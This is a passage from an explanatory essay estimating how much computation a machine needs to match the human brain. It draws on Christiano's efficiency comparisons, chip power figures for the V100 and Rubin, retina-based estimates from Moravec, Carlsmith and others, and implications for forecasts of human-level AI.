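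Removing noise is the only change in the table that might save a large share of operations across most of the brain. Better methods could save far more on some tasks, but nobody knows how many of the brain's tasks have such methods.

### Why the savings don't multiply

It is tempting to estimate a saving for each limit and multiply them together. But most savings apply to only part of the brain's work. If a change makes a share p of the operations s times cheaper, the fraction that remains is

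(1 − p) + p/s.

If a better method eliminated 10% of the brain's operations, the other 90% would remain. Reducing the total a hundredfold would require changes that affect at least 99% of the operations.

Suppose reliable parts make all operations five times cheaper, regular wiring makes 30% of them another five times cheaper, and serial methods make a different 10% a hundred times cheaper. Multiplying the three factors gives a saving of 2,500. The fraction that actually remains is

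1/5 × (0.6 + 0.3/5 + 0.1/100) = 0.13,

which is a saving of less than eightfold. These numbers are invented, but real savings would shrink in the same way.

Savings can also overlap. A patch of cortex may have regular wiring because many of its neurons are near-copies that average out noise. An engineer who has already replaced the copies with one reliable unit can't save those operations again by simplifying the wiring.

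Lifting one limit can cancel the benefit of lifting another. For example, an engineer might replace a pool of rarely firing neurons with one reliable unit, but if that unit uses abundant power to signal constantly, the machine may perform as many operations as the brain.

### How engineered devices compare with evolved ones

Paul Christiano compared devices built by engineers with their biological counterparts by how much energy or mass each needs for a given level of performance. To compare the cost of making them, he converted the devices' prices into energy at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour and valued living tissue by the energy in its fat and protein.

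For example, a solar panel costs about $1 per watt, and that money could buy as much energy as the panel produces in 20,000 hours of full sun. At five hours of full sun a day, the panel takes 4,000 days to produce that much energy. The fastest-growing water plants double in about half a day, so by this measure they are about 10,000 times better. The table gives his results, with a range where his summary and detailed calculations differ.

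| Engineered device | Evolved counterpart | Measure | Engineered device is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | Kidney | Energy used | 100 to 1,000 times worse |
| Artificial heart | Heart | Energy used | 10 to 100 times worse |
| Solar panel | Leaf | Share of sunlight captured | About 10 times better |
| Solar panel | Water plant | Time to repay the energy of making it | 10,000 times worse |
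| Plant that makes liquid fuel | Liver | Time to repay the energy of making it | 100 to 1,000 times worse |
| Camera sensor | Eye | Overall performance for its power | 1,000 to 10,000 times worse |
| Machines that move | Animals | Energy used | 100 times worse |
| V100 chip | Brain | Operations per second per watt | 10 to 100 times worse |
| V100 chip | Brain | Energy to make it | 10,000 to 100,000 times worse |

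Christiano concluded that human artefacts are typically two to three orders of magnitude less efficient than their biological counterparts, with a further gap in the cost of making them. He found the gap surprisingly small and consistent.

The individual figures are rough. The kidneys use roughly 8% of the body's resting energy, or about 6 watts, but Christiano guessed half a watt because they make up about 0.5% of its mass. Correcting this shrinks the gap with a dialysis machine from about 340-fold to less than 30-fold. Christiano acknowledges that the examples also aren't a fair sample. Hardly anyone tries to build an artificial organ that would be useless if it were a hundred times less efficient than the real one, so the hardest cases are missing.

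His figure for computing is also out of date. He credited the V100, a 2017 chip, with 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s at 300 watts and the brain with 10^15 FLOP/s at 20 watts, which makes the brain 300 times as efficient. He then reduced the gap by about a factor of ten, partly because the brain probably needs less precise arithmetic than the chip provides and partly because 10^15 might be too high.

The same calculation gives a much smaller gap for Rubin, a chip that NVIDIA began producing in volume in 2026. NVIDIA says a 100-megawatt data centre can run 40,000 of them, or 2.5 kilowatts per chip.

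| Chip and precision | FLOP/s per watt | Brain's advantage if it does 10^15 FLOP/s | Brain's advantage if it does 10^14 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100, 16-bit | 1.7 × 10^11 | 300 times | 30 times |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 1.6 × 10^12 | 31 times | 3 times |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 7.0 × 10^12 | 7 times | None (chip 1.4 times better) |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 1.4 × 10^13 | 4 times | None (chip 2.8 times better) |

The comparison is inexact because the Rubin figures are peak rates, whereas Christiano credited the V100 with only about half of its peak. On the other hand, the 2.5 kilowatts is a share of the whole data centre's power, while the V100's 300 watts covers only the chip. Even so, the gap has shrunk from two to three orders of magnitude to about one order of magnitude, or to nothing if the brain's work takes only 10^14 FLOP/s.

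None of this can establish how many operations a machine needs, because the comparison starts by assuming a number for the brain. The other examples measure energy and mass, so they are more relevant to how much power a machine would use. If Christiano's rule held for whole minds, a machine that matched a person would use 2 to 20 kilowatts, which would cost 10 cents to $1 an hour at his energy price. Such a machine could use a thousand times as much energy as the brain while performing a tenth as many operations.

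### Testing the argument on the retina

The retina is a better test because researchers know fairly well what it does. They can estimate how many operations a machine needs to do the same job and compare that with how many the retina performs. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimated that the retina performs at least 10^10 operations a second, counting at least one multiplication at each of about a billion synapses roughly 12 times a second.

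Moravec's estimate for a machine, mentioned earlier, is ten times lower. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, treats each of the million fibres in the optic nerve as reporting edges or motion in one patch of the image, ten times a second. Robot-vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each report, so the whole retina takes

10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions a second.

Newer estimates come from neural networks that predict when the retina's ganglion cells will fire. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained a three-layer network on salamander cells. Its predictions had a correlation above 0.7 with the real responses, and the cells' own variability limits that correlation to about 0.8. Carlsmith estimates that such a network needs 10^7 FLOP/s per cell, or 10^13 for a human retina, and that a network Batty and colleagues (2017) trained on primate cells needs about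 10^8 per cell, or 10^14 in all. These totals are 10,000 and 100,000 times Moravec's.

Part of the difference comes from the task. Moravec counted only edges and motion, but the retina also anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, adjusts to light levels and suppresses signals during rapid eye movements. The networks must also predict each cell's spikes, and some details of those spikes may not matter for vision.

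The extra functions probably don't explain a factor of 10,000, though, because one network can perform several of them at once. *Adaptation of retinal discriminability to natural scenes* reports that a three-layer network trained only on natural scenes also reproduced many of the retina's responses to motion and patterns. In *Temporal prediction captures retinal spiking responses across animal species*, Taylor, Zenke and colleagues (2026) trained a network of spiking units to predict natural films about 100 milliseconds ahead while keeping its simulated energy use low. The network developed motion anticipation and responses to missing flashes without specific training for either.

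The size of the networks probably matters more. Researchers chose the networks to predict well, not to use as few operations as possible. The three-layer network uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, nearly all of it to process the image, and extra ganglion cells can share that processing. It therefore uses 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s per cell in a typical experiment with about ten cells, but only 10^7 if it serves 2,500 cells. Carlsmith used the lower figure and wasn't sure how many cells to assume.

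He also compares these networks with EfficientNet-B2, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. At ten pictures a second, it uses about 10^10 FLOP/s, half as much as the three-layer retina model. Yet each picture contains 60 times as many input values as the retina model's small black-and-white patch. EfficientNet-B2 has to detect edges and much else to recognise objects, so the retina model probably uses far more operations than necessary.

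But the models could also leave out something important. The ones Carlsmith reviewed didn't adapt to changing light. *Biophysical neural adaptation mechanisms* describes a later network that includes adaptation in the light-sensitive cells. This improved its predictions for primate ganglion cells when the light varied strongly. Markus Meister told Carlsmith that three variables are enough to describe this adaptation, so including it may add few operations.

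Extending a retina estimate to the whole brain adds more uncertainty. Moravec got his earlier figure of 10^13 operations a second by multiplying by the number of neurons, as he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*. Multiplying by volume instead gave him 10^14. Carlsmith tries several multipliers.

| Scale up by | Brain compared with retina | From Moravec's 10^9 | From the networks' 10^13 to 10^14 |
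|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^18 |
| Energy | 4 × 10^3 | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 to 4 × 10^17 |
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10^3 to 10^5 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 4 × 10^16 to 10^19 |
| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^20 |

The results span eight orders of magnitude. Moravec preferred scaling by mass and volume because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Anders Sandberg, who studies brain emulation, preferred scaling by neuron count because the retina and the rest of the brain are built differently. The retina also learns less than the cortex and has fewer feedback connections, so the rest of the brain may need more operations per neuron. Moravec thought the rest of the brain would need fewer, because he considered the retina unusually efficient.

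A machine may need only a tenth as many operations as the retina's synapses perform to detect edges and motion. Existing networks that predict everything the retina sends to the brain use 1,000 to 10,000 times as many operations as its synapses do. Carlsmith treats these high figures as weak evidence that the brain needs more compute than his main range. They are even weaker evidence that a machine couldn't use less compute than the brain, because nobody has found the smallest network that could make these predictions.

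### Could a machine need more operations than the brain?

A machine that closely imitates a brain has to calculate physical processes that simply happen in cells. Programmers once simulated the 6502, a simple microprocessor from the 1970s, one transistor at a time. The simulation ran a thousand times slower than the chip on a computer with a clock about a thousand times faster, so it needed about a million times as many clock cycles to do the same work.

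Imitating a neuron could take a lot of compute for similar reasons. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 synapses that each receive one spike a second. A spike then arrives every millisecond on average, and adding its effect takes 1 FLOP. Now suppose the dendrites have 100 sections that each transform their input before passing it on. Updating every section each millisecond, at 1 to 10 FLOP each, takes 100 to 1,000 times as many operations. A simulation could avoid most of these operations by updating only the section the spike reached, but not if the other sections kept changing in ways that mattered.

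Some neurons also have electrical synapses, which pass current directly from cell to cell. These have no separate spikes to count, so a simulation with one-millisecond steps would update each one 1,000 times a second. Electrical synapses are much rarer than chemical ones, but they would have to be more than 1,000 times rarer to add little to the total.

The 6502 example also supports the view that a machine could need less compute than the brain. A programmer who knows what the chip's instructions do can reproduce its results without simulating any transistors. The compute a simulation needs therefore depends on how well the programmer understands the chip.

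In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec (2000) says that the compute needed depends on how large a part of the brain each program replaces. Copying every neuron takes the most compute but requires little insight beyond good models of neurons and a wiring diagram. His own estimate assumes programs that each do the job of a few hundred neurons, such as detecting an edge. Programs that replace larger parts could need still less compute, but they would be harder to find. He thought the most efficient human-like program might be superhumanly difficult to devise and might still need many times the power of a personal computer of the time.

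The earlier objection to Cannell's comparison with graphics chips, that FLOPs and synaptic operations are different units, applies here too. The commenter who made it on *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* argued that brains and machines can be compared fairly only on whole tasks, and that nobody knew what a machine would need for the hardest tasks.

Such comparisons are now possible for some kinds of reasoning. In the physics test described earlier, the best AI agent solved problems for less than $3 each, and a typical problem would take a leading expert up to about a day. Suppose $3 pays for an hour on a chip that performs 10^15 FLOP/s, or 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in total. If the expert's brain performs 10^15 operations a second, it performs the same number in an hour and eight times as many in an eight-hour day. Prices are a poor guide to compute, so this estimate could easily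 be wrong by a factor of ten, but it suggests that a machine can do this kind of reasoning with roughly as many operations as a brain, or somewhat fewer.

### What each answer means for forecasts

Carlsmith distinguishes the least compute that could do the brain's tasks from the compute needed by a machine that engineers can find and train. Forecasts depend on the second figure, which could be much higher. Early forecasters such as Moravec and Ray Kurzweil predicted when affordable computers would match the brain, so their dates depend on how much compute they assumed this would take. If affordable compute doubles every two years, a hundredfold error in that assumption moves the date by about 13 years.

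If a machine needs much less compute than the brain's activity suggests, hardware has been sufficient for human-level AI for years, and progress has depended on software and data. A forecast based on the brain's activity would then give too late a date for human-level AI. Training would probably take less compute too, since it consists largely of running the system many times.

If a machine needs at least as much compute as the brain, hardware could hold back progress for longer. But by late 2026 it would do so only if the requirement were very high, because a single Rubin chip performs 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, four times Carlsmith's central figure.

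The answer now matters more for how many such machines could run at once than for whether one could run at all. At 8-bit precision, NVIDIA's 100-megawatt data centre performs 7 × 10^20 FLOP/s. That is enough for 70 million machines that need 10^13 FLOP/s each, but only 7,000 that need 10^17. Memory could be a tighter limit. The centre's chips hold 12 petabytes, enough for the synapses of only 12 to 120 different brains at one byte per synapse. Copies of the same system could share one set of weights, so the centre could run many identical minds much more easily than many different ones.

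The requirement also affects who can build advanced AI. Another commenter on the prize announcement argued that if any superhuman AI needed at least 10 kilowatts, governments would have some hope of controlling who creates it, whereas a system that needed little power could run in anyone's basement. A reply pointed out that a single data-centre rack uses about 10 kilowatts. A small company could therefore run even a machine that used 500 times the brain's power.
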